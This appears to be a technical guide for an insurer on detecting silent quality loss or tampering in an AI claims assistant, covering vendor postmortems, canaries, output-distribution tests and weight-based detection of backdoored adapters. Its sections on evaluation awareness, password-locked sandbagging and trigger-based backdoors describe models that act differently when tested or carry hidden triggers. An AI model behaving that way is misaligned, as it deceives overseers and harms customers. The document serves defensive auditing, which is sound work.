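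On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. A canary that runs each task straight through would not trigger this bug, because its sessions are never idle. The insurer should leave a few test sessions idle for more than an hour before continuing them.

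On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It did not publish the number of tasks, which makes it hard to judge whether the drop was due to chance. At least one score is also more likely to fall by chance when many evaluations are run, though a similar drop in two models makes that explanation less likely. A supplier's skill could contain a similar instruction.

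Anthropic announced remedies after both episodes. Most of them answer a particular failure.

| Remedy | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| 2025: evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations | Noisy tests that missed all three bugs |
| 2025: continuous evaluation on production systems | Routing errors, which tests elsewhere do not meet |
| 2025: checks for unexpected characters | Corrupted output |
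| 2025: better tools for investigating user reports | The slow path from complaint to cause, given limits on reading private conversations |
| 2026: more staff on the exact public build | Differences between what staff and customers use |
| 2026: automated code review with access to more of the code | The reasoning bug, which Opus 4.7 found when given the full context |
| 2026: a broad suite and line-by-line ablation for every prompt change | The word limit |
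| 2026: trial periods and gradual release | Changes that trade intelligence for something else |

Testing the public build might still have missed the reasoning bug, because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public builds that Anthropic tested.

The postmortem may not explain every complaint. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude reasoned less and edited sooner. InfoQ considers the symptoms consistent with Anthropic's three causes. But Okoth describes an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions in which reasoning fell sharply in late February, before the earliest change Anthropic named.

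### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small problems rather than one large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to free space in its context. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made some answers switch language mid-sentence.

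The team tested the live infrastructure, comparing hardware types, versions of the program and two months of prompt changes. It also removed more than 60 internal feature switches and moved all OpenAI staff to the set-up customers used. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that served it. Several suspected causes were harmless, including web search and two stray line breaks near the tool descriptions.

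Customers were connecting more add-ons (MCP tools) over time, and the team recommended minimal set-ups because of its evaluation results. It did not publish those results, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The investigation also missed a fault. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026 and, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security change that reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI's report. The change altered the settings that Codex passed to other programs on the user's computer. Fitch says the software then fell back to another mode without an obvious error, but only in public releases and only on computers set up in certain ways. Tests on OpenAI's own servers could not be expected to reproduce this.

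### Independent daily trackers

Marginlab, an outside company, has also tried to detect these losses, using a tracker it built in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks a day through the ordinary Claude Code program and reports tokens, running time and tool calls as well as the pass rate. By Marginlab's calculation, a change must reach 13.8 points to be significant on one day's 50 results, 4.8 points on a week's 350 and 2.3 points on a month's 1,400.

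On 6 April 2026, StanAngeloff pointed out in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a discussion among developers, that the tracker read "Nominal". The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both active that day. A loss of two or three points from the effort setting would have been too small for the weekly figure to show. And if the tracker's tasks ran without an hour's pause, they could not have triggered the reasoning bug.

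A second tracker did find a drop. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reported that Claude Code's pass rate had fallen to 52% after about a week of decline, from a baseline of 65% for Opus 4.7. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three model versions. Each version has its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days, so an upgrade does not hide a later decline. By Marginlab's thresholds, a 13-point drop would be convincing over a week but not on a single day of 50 tasks. No provider has confirmed a cause. Brown also sells access to competing models and promotes the service in the same post.

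Both companies began investigating after complaints, and their ordinary tests had not flagged a problem. The trackers are useful because they test the product as customers receive it. But they use public coding tasks without the operator's own add-ons, so an insurer would learn almost nothing from them about its policy server.

### How many tasks it takes to meet rare harm

If harm affects a share *f* of tasks, the chance that *n* random tasks include none of them is

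$$P(\text{none}) = (1-f)^n$$

For a 95% chance of including at least one, *n* must be about 3/*f*.

| Share of tasks affected | Chance that 500 tasks include none | Tasks for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Practically zero | 18 |
| 0.8% | 1.8% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 61% | About 3,000 |
| 0.03% | 86% | About 10,000 |

The last row matches Anthropic's estimate for the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5. Even a test set of 10,000 tasks would only be large enough to trigger such harm, not to detect it, because operators couldn't tell a few extra failures from the roughly 1,500 that are normal at 85% accuracy.

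Targeted tasks avoid the problem when the operator can guess where harm might occur. Suppose one claim in 3,000 depends on an endorsement for gradual water damage. A random set of 500 claims will usually contain none of these. The insurer can instead collect or write roughly 35 such claims and score them separately.

Varied tasks help when the operator knows what kind of feature might matter but not which value. Suppose the insurer works with 2,000 contractors, and a tampered adapter makes the assistant refuse valid claims when one particular name appears. The insurer can take claims that the assistant almost always gets right and run 2,000 copies, each with a different contractor's name. The correct decision does not depend on the name, so nobody has to label the copies. If the assistant normally fails 0.5% of these claims, about ten copies will fail by chance. Repeating each failed copy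 five times will separate the chance failures from the one caused by the trigger. Tasks too easy to reveal general damage work best for this search because they produce few chance failures.

The insurer can vary several features at once. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the claim involves a leak or the customer has claimed before, produce 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen claims can cover every combination of any two features. This method would find harm that depends on a pair of features if the harm is consistent. It would miss harm triggered by a feature the insurer did not think to vary, such as an odd phrase in a surveyor's notes.

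### When a model can recognise the test

A canary also fails if the model behaves well only when it is being tested. The ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

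The models were partly recognising the style of the transcripts. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that had written a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. The benchmark measures what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they consider during ordinary work if they are being tested, or act on the answer.

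Research suggests that some models behave differently when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also describes a model that researchers trained to write one kind of code annotation in tests and omit it in real use. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model's behaviour depend on whether it appears to be under test, and third-party adapters are made by fine-tuning.

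An operator can look for signs that a model recognizes when it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam said it was being tested in safety evaluations and in live traffic. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak tests, which suggests that those tests looked artificial. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this warning, since it found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

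A better defence is to make the test tasks match the real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the tasks are the same in both settings, anything about them that makes a model suspect a test will also do so in real use, so the results remain representative. This helps only if the surroundings match too, so the insurer should remove clues such as files named "test_017", round sums and claims that all carry the same date. It can also mix test claims into the live queue, provided that the assistant's recommendations on them cannot lead to a payment.

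### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether skilled testers can detect it. One team prepared five models and fine-tuned two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each sandbagging model's score by at least 10 points on at least one test. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as frequent double negatives.

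A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models among the five. It could read their answers, vary the prompts and examine internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate, but the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly, and their answers contained little evidence of sandbagging.

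Training on a single correct example from the same test restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but examples from other tests did not work. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training as a way to remove sandbagging, though it is less reliable for detecting it because some harmless models also improved. To try this, an operator would need to own or host the model and suspect the right kind of task.

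Unlike those testers, the insurer can run its model without the adapter. If the model does better on some claims without it, that is a reason to investigate, whatever the cause. But an adapter that a supplier has tampered with would more likely do the opposite of sandbagging, performing well on the canary and badly on selected customers' claims. The canary score would then stay at 85%, and training on test examples would have no lost performance to restore. The insurer could instead run a random sample of real claims with and without the adapter and have handlers check those where the recommendations differ. Real claims contain any trigger that affects customers, though a trigger that is rare in the insurer's daily work will be just as rare in the sample.

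## Can changes in a model's ordinary outputs reveal that something has been altered?

A canary needs tasks with agreed answers, and a paired test needs the approved version running alongside the current one. An operator that has neither can still compare a system's current outputs with saved earlier ones. It can send the same prompts each week or monitor the answers customers receive. Differences in the answers to fixed prompts come from the system or from chance, but differences in live traffic may also come from changes in what customers send.

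### The hypothesis that nothing has changed

Sampling makes answers vary, so two different replies to the same prompt prove nothing. Output tests therefore compare how often a system gives each possible answer. If *P*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the approved system answers prompt *x* with text *y*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the current system, the hypothesis is

$$P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every test prompt } x$$

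The test raises an alarm if the answers would be unlikely under this hypothesis. It cannot just count how often each answer appears, because there are too many possible answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible 50-token texts has 256 digits. Each method therefore reduces the answers to something simpler, and the simplification it uses determines which changes it can detect.

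### Comparing one feature of the text

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reduces each answer to a single number, such as its word count. It then finds the largest gap between the two sets of answers:

$$D=\max_x\,|F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of old answers with a value of at most *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the new answers. Suppose 60% of the insurer's approved letters had 200 words or fewer, but only 45% of this month's do. Then *D* is at least 0.15. With 500 letters in each set, a gap above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level, so the letters have changed.

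*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to invented reviews, news stories and tweets, mixing the outputs of two older OpenAI models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each set, word count detected a 3-percentage-point change in the mix in 97% of comparisons but never a 2-point change. With 22,000 texts, it detected a 2-point change 84% of the time but never a 1-point change.

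These rates may be worse on fresh text. In two 1-point comparisons that used another feature, the *P* values were 0.995 and 1.000. Independent samples are rarely that similar, so the two sets probably shared many texts.

A second experiment more closely resembles a supplier changing one line of a skill. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then added a line to its instructions calling it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and told it to ignore that line. Individual reviews still looked ordinary, but the average sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.584 to 0.420, and the test detected the change easily. A line about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the score, to 0.480. An operator who saw only the scores could have detected both changes but would probably have misidentified the cause of the second.

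### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, the formula is:

$$\text{MMD}=E[k(y,y')]+E[k(z,z')]-2\,E[k(y,z)]$$

Here *y* and *y'* are two answers from the approved system, *z* and *z'* are two from the current one, and *E* means the average over many pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. The version of *k* that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If the system has not changed, answers from different dates are on average as similar as answers from the same date, and the MMD is zero apart from random variation.

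Suppose the assistant answers each claim with either "pay claim" or "refuse claim". The approved version outputs "pay claim" 80% of the time and the current version 50%. The second word always matches, which adds 1 to each similarity. The first word matches in 68% of pairs from the approved version (0.8² + 0.2²), 50% of pairs from the current version and 50% of mixed pairs. The MMD is 1.68 + 1.50 − 2 × 1.50 = 0.18.

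To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, the operator pools the old and new answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value as large as the original, the difference is statistically significant.

The test needs only text, and the reference can be the same service's output from an earlier date. The insurer could therefore save answers on the day it approves a system and compare later answers with them, even if it can no longer call an old version of a tool server.

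Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized models and on watermarked ones, whose text carries a hidden statistical mark. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. This was true even when the model was trained on code and tested with Wikipedia passages, so the test prompts don't need to match the subject of the change. But this fine-tuning changed all the model's weights, and a small adapter may be harder to detect.

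They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same measure to an agent's choice of tools. It records which tool the model picks for each request in a fixed set and compares the frequencies. The insurer could use this to see whether a new tool description had made its assistant choose the policy server less often.

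### Using a copy of the model as a reference

An operator that has the model's weights can also measure how typical each answer is of the unaltered model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for a company that rents an open-weight model and wants to know whether the provider has altered it. The company sends 100 prompts to the provider, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt on its own copy of the model.

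The copy then scores every answer. At each token in the answer, it ranks all possible tokens by probability and takes the logarithm of the actual token's rank. The score is the average of these logarithms. If the provider's answer scores higher than 93 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is 0.93. When the two models are the same, the 100 percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten above 0.9. If 30 are above 0.9, the models almost certainly differ.

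*DiFR* (2025) points out that the rank-based test needs the reference model's token probabilities, while the MMD test needs only samples of text. Neither test requires the two systems to share a sampling seed.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that the provider altered from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power over that range. A perfect test would score almost 1. The rank-based test scored at least 0.86 for hidden jailbreak instructions, 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits, and 0.13 or less for models quantized to 8 bits. They also trained LoRA adapters on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers. The test detected both kinds of adapter within the first pass through the training data, which is the most direct evidence here that output tests can reveal an adapter.

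Honest providers also differ from one another. They choose their own temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and may add default instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to ignore differences of this kind, which affect most answers, and look for the few answers that another model wrote. They score each answer as follows:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

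The surprisal *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to token *t*. *H*ₜ is the surprisal expected at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. If an answer has a total surprisal of 55, and the expected total was 40 with a standard deviation of 4, then *z* is 3.75.

The method first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero, which removes the effect of shifts common to all the answers. It then counts the answers with a *z* above 3. Mei and colleagues set the alarm limit by running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the reference model. In their four main set-ups, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

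With 200 requests, the method usually detected a provider that sent 10% of them to another model. It was weakest against the previous release of the same model, and had zero power against one deployment of that release. Adapted versions of the rank-based and MMD tests also had zero power when calibrated on the same range of legitimate configurations. An alarm means only that the answers do not fit any configuration the auditor had listed. One provider that openly added its own instructions set off the alarm in 79 to 99% of audits.

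Mei and colleagues did not test adapters or steering vectors. A steering vector that shifts every answer slightly may resemble a change in temperature, which the method is designed not to flag.

### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where a model's two most probable first tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and a low temperature magnifies the effect. For example, if two tokens both have a score of 2.0 and an altered adapter raises one of them to 2.05, that token's probability rises from 50% to about 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

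To find these prompts, they send short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose first output token varies. They save 50 answers to each of five such prompts. A later check needs only three new one-token answers per prompt.

In tests on nine small models, the method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.9. The changes were fine-tuning (including LoRA), pruning (setting some weights to zero) and random noise in the weights. After a single step of fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.87. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the next-best text-only method, a version of the MMD test, reached an AUROC of 0.61.

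Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. They searched 131 services for usable prompts and found them on 78%, so not every service is suitable.

The insurer would have to search for ties with its own instructions and add-ons loaded. Even then, the method cannot detect that a policy server has started to omit records, because the model produces its first token before it calls any tool.

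| Test | What the operator needs | Requests per check | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (Dima and colleagues) | Saved answers | 11,000 to 22,000 | 97% for a 3-point change in the mix of two models | None in five comparisons of a model with itself |
| MMD (Gao and colleagues) | Saved answers or a reference model | 250 | Median of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models | Set at 5% |
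| Rank-based (Zhu and colleagues) | Model weights | 100 | Average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions, 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit models | 5.8 to 9.4% for the same model on another type of processor |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Model weights | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced | At most 6.9% on 26 honest services |
| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues) | Saved answers | 15, one token each | AUROC of 0.9 | No rate given for a fixed alarm limit |

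The detection figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested different changes. Replacing a model is usually easier to detect than quantizing it.

### An audit that found weak detection

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such methods work against a provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. For smaller models quantized to 8 bits, the rate at which the MMD test detected the substitution stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the same as an alarm that went off at random 5% of the time.

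The test worked better on larger models, but when the provider altered only 20% of requests, its power again fell to about 5%. This is because if a share ρ of answers comes from an altered system, the MMD is only ρ² times its full value. In the two-word example, altering 20% of the answers lowers the MMD from 0.18 to 0.0072. A fault like Anthropic's routing error, which began with 0.8% of requests, would be far harder to detect this way.

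Other methods did no better at recognising quantized models. AI classifiers trained to distinguish the original model's text from the quantized model's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and a provider could change the answer by adding an instruction.

These results look worse than Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4%, but that median includes 4-bit models and watermarks, which alter the text more than 8-bit quantization does. Zhu and colleagues also found that neither the MMD test nor their own could reliably detect most 8-bit models.

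Cai and colleagues also warn that differences in serving software can produce false results. They sent 100 prompts to several providers with random sampling switched off and ran the same prompts on their own computers. The providers' outputs never matched the local ones exactly.

Zhu and colleagues traced one false result to a provider's service that left out the space at the start of each answer, shifting every later character by one position. The MMD test flagged the service every time, but only 21% of the time once they restored the space.

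An operator can reduce this problem by collecting its reference answers in batches through the live system, on several days and at different hours. It should then compare some of these batches with one another. If these comparisons set off the alarm, the limit is too strict.

### Why a difference is not the same as harm

Output tests show that a system's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of versions of the same models on programming problems. They found that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of outputs differ, accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between versions. Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both versions got almost every problem wrong in different ways.

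A new add-on should change a system's outputs, since that is why the operator bought it. The insurer's warm-tone vector would set off a sentiment test on its first day, and a good adapter for policy wording would probably set off the MMD test. In Zhu's experiments, the harmless adapters triggered the alarm along with the harmful ones.

A small difference in outputs can also come with real harm. In the audit by Cai and colleagues, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B scored 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems, while the original scored 20.4%. This evidence is weak because all four runs of the 8-bit version gave exactly the same score, which is odd at a temperature that should make runs differ. An add-on that makes a model wrongly refuse one type of claim may leave the wording of every other letter unchanged, so twenty-five general prompts would not reveal the problem.

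These tests are therefore best for checking whether an approved add-on has changed since its approval. The insurer could choose 25 claim files, including some that require each tool server, and save at least ten of the system's answers for each file on the day it approves the system. If a weekly comparison with new answers flags a change, the insurer should run its canary tasks to check whether decisions have got worse. It also has to allow for false alarms from repeated testing.

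For files on the insurer's own servers, such as the adapter, checking that every byte is unchanged takes less work and is more certain than testing outputs. Output tests are more useful for add-ons that run elsewhere, because a supplier can change a tool server without sending the insurer anything new.

An operator could make the test measure quality by scoring each answer only as right or wrong. The MMD then depends only on the difference in accuracy. But the operator again needs agreed answers, and the test can no longer detect changes that don't affect accuracy.

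### Signals in live traffic

Fixed prompts cover only the cases that the operator thought to include. Live traffic includes every case that affects customers, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes that few organisations have reliable ways to assess outputs in production beyond error rates and response times. A system can do well on both measures, and on availability, while giving wrong answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 53% of the public incidents it could verify were silent.

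*Evaluation Blindness* recommends also tracking the length of answers, their similarity to baseline answers, task-specific signs of quality and the age of retrieved data. Tracking the data's age would expose the repair-cost server that returns last year's prices, if the supplier dates its prices honestly. The table applies the common signals to the insurer.

| Signal | A fault it might reveal | What it misses |
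|---|---|---|
| Answer length | A skill update shortens the explanations | A wrong decision in a letter of normal length |
| Refusals and referrals | An adapter suppresses referrals to handlers | Wrong recommendations on claims the assistant would never have referred |
| Retries | A tool server returns malformed data | Plausible data that the assistant accepts at once |
| Tool calls | A new description draws the assistant away from the policy server | The right call with an incomplete reply |
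| Corrections by handlers or customers | Handlers overrule more of the repair estimates | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| Graded samples | A general rise in the error rate | Rare harm, and errors that the graders also make |

Researchers appear to have done much less to measure the reliability of most of these signals than that of the output tests. The signals could also miss some problems, since the missing endorsement would cause no retries or extra tool calls, and the refusal letters would be of normal length.

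*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, lists biased feedback, delayed labels and incomplete records among the limits of signals from live systems. Biased feedback can make a loss of quality look like an improvement. For example, customers often appeal against a wrongful refusal but rarely complain about being paid too much. If an altered add-on replaces 20 wrongful refusals with 40 overpayments, the number of errors doubles and complaints fall. Complaints are still worth reading, since users noticed the faults in Anthropic's products before the company's tests detected them.

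Graded samples give the most direct measure of quality. The insurer can have handlers check a random sample of recommendations, but a small sample can reveal only a large change. An AI grader can cover many more claims if people correct for its mistakes. Suppose the grader marks 12% of 2,000 recommendations as wrong. Handlers check a random 100 of the 2,000 and find 15 errors, while the grader had marked 12 of the same 100 as wrong. Adding the three-point difference to the grader's 12% gives an estimated error rate of 15%. The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 100 checks.

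*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many AI-made ones. In a question-answering test, the method's false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target, and more accurate AI graders gave tighter estimates. But the experiment made errors more frequent by introducing questions the model could not answer, while leaving the model unchanged. The alarm correctly detected the increase, but an operator could easily have wrongly blamed an add-on.

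*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that raising an alarm when a live signal crosses a single fixed limit was simple and effective. It also warns that the monitor is only as good as the signal, and that a fixed limit ignores normal changes over time. For example, the assistant may make more tool calls late in a long claim than at its start. The paper suggests combining signals and running more targeted checks after an alarm.

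### When the users change and the model does not

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how users' requests change, using a collection of a million real prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. In a small sample they read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format. Such prompts could easily lead to longer answers and more tool calls. An operator monitoring only the outputs might wrongly conclude that an add-on had changed.

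Two random selections of prompts scored 0.96 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, prompts from different groups of users 0.61, and prompts from different regions only 0.05.

To see whether such shifts matter, they trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model whose training data included prompts like those in the test, and chose the better answer. Across 192 combinations, the models with mismatched training lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A model can lose a comparison with an answer that is only slightly worse, so this figure doesn't mean accuracy fell by 73%.

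The average also combines very different results. When the mismatch was between time periods, the mismatched models did only slightly worse, losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%. When it was between user groups or between regions, they lost about 88% and won at most 2%. The size of the shift in prompts cannot explain this gap, because prompts differed slightly more between periods than between user groups. The gap may be partly because both models in the time comparisons had trained on the earlier prompts. The study is stronger evidence that requests change than it is of how much quality an ordinary deployed model loses when they do.

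An operator can separate some of these effects by comparing similar cases. Suppose the insurer's assistant refers 10% of ordinary claims and 30% of storm claims to a handler. In a normal month, one claim in ten concerns a storm, and the overall referral rate is 12%. After a bad storm, four claims in ten concern a storm, and the overall rate rises to 18%, although the assistant treats each type of claim as before. If the insurer calculates the rate for each type of claim and weights the types as in a normal month, the result is still 12%.

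This correction works only for differences that the insurer records. Storm claims may also be harder than usual in ways it does not record, such as more missing surveys or damage from several causes. The insurer can check for this by rerunning a sample of last month's claims through the current system, with live tool calls, and comparing the new recommendations with the saved ones. If the recommendations for the old claims are unchanged but the live figures have moved, the new claims are the likely cause. If the recommendations for the old claims have changed too, something in the system or its data has probably changed.

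## Can an adapter be checked by examining its weights?

Tests that run the model can miss harm that depends on a trigger. The adapter's weights hold whatever it learned, whether or not the trigger appears, so an operator that has the file can analyse them once per version without running the model. Several research groups have built detectors that do this. Most work well on adapters made the same way as their training examples, but much less well on others.

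### What the numbers in an adapter show

An adapter adds (α/*r*)*BA* to a weight matrix. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits *BA* into at most *r* simple parts:

$$BA=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one pattern in the activation, *v*ᵢ, and adds one direction, *u*ᵢ, to the matrix's output. The singular value σᵢ sets the strength of that part. Two useful summaries follow from these values:

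$$\|BA\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\qquad\qquad E_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The Frobenius norm, on the left, measures the overall size of the change. *E*₁ is the share of the squared size, or energy, that comes from the strongest part.

Suppose one rank-4 adapter has singular values (6, 2, 1, 1) and another has (3, 3, 3, 3). Their norms are similar, at about 6.5 and 6, but the largest singular value accounts for 86% of the energy in the first adapter and only 25% in the second. The first adapter therefore acts mostly along one direction, while the second acts equally strongly along four.

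A backdoor might look like the first adapter, because it links one trigger to one response. A harmless adapter that teaches the model to write every date in the same format might also look like the first one.

The factor α/*r* multiplies all the singular values equally, so it changes the norm but not the energy share. An operator will notice a wrong α in the configuration file only if they include α/*r* when calculating the norm and know what norm to expect.

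### A detector that uses 20 numbers

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for an adapter's change to each of four attention matrices. These matrices produce the queries, the keys, the values (the information that the model draws from each token) and the attention output. The statistics are:

- the largest singular value
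- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all of them, without squaring (60% and 25% in the example above)
- the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few parts dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

The calculation is cheap, because the singular values of a large rank-16 update can be found from a matrix of only 16 by 16 numbers. The detector used one layer of the model, the 21st, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression then turned them into a probability that the adapter was poisoned:

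$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_{20}x_{20})}}$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*₂₀ are the statistics, rescaled to be comparable, and the regression learns *b* and the weights *w* from labelled examples.

The researchers used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters as examples for each of three models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 3 billion parameters. The benign adapters came from eight public datasets, covering tasks such as arithmetic and programming. The poisoned adapters were trained to give an attacker's output after either a rare token or a short phrase. This trigger appeared in 1, 3 or 5% of their training data. The detector then correctly classified all 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for each model.

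The test adapters were new only in that they came from different random slices of the data. They used four of the same eight datasets, the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates, so the result shows that the detector recognises new copies of familiar backdoors. Even for adapters like these, zero false alarms on 50 benign adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

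The most informative statistic also differed between models. It was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma, and the share of the largest singular value for Qwen. The researchers trained a separate detector for each model, so the insurer would need several hundred labelled adapters to train a detector for its own model.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained a neural network on the raw changes to the query and value matrices in every layer. They made 13,300 adapters and tested the network on a fifth of them. Its accuracy was 98 to 100% in nearly every comparison. It also worked on kinds of attack, adapter types and ranks that were missing from its training examples, which is a harder test than the one Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set, although the same team had made all the adapters.

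### One statistic on three models

Lelle reported in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026) that a single number computed from an adapter's weights could be enough to detect a backdoor. Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model label as harmless every injection that followed a certain citation of a technical standard. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 95.7%.

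For each adapter, Lelle calculated the norms of its 196 matrix updates, adjusted them for matrix size, and took their standard deviation. The standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones. But the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean value, and four adapters are too few to show reliably how much clean adapters vary.

The table shows what happened on two other models. The middle columns give the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

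| Model | Adapters | Standard deviation of norms | Average norm | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 clean, 30 poisoned | 1.00 | 0.98 | AUROC of 1.00 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 4 clean, 19 poisoned | 0.65 | 0.68 | Right on all 7 adapters tried |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3 clean, 3 poisoned | 0.56 | 1.00 | Right on all 4 adapters tried |

On the larger Qwen model, changing the random seed used in training affected the norms more than poisoning did. Yet with 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor attack worked 96% of the time on that model, compared with 31% on the smaller one.

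On Llama, the average norm separated the adapters perfectly. But with only six adapters, a useless statistic would do so by chance one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

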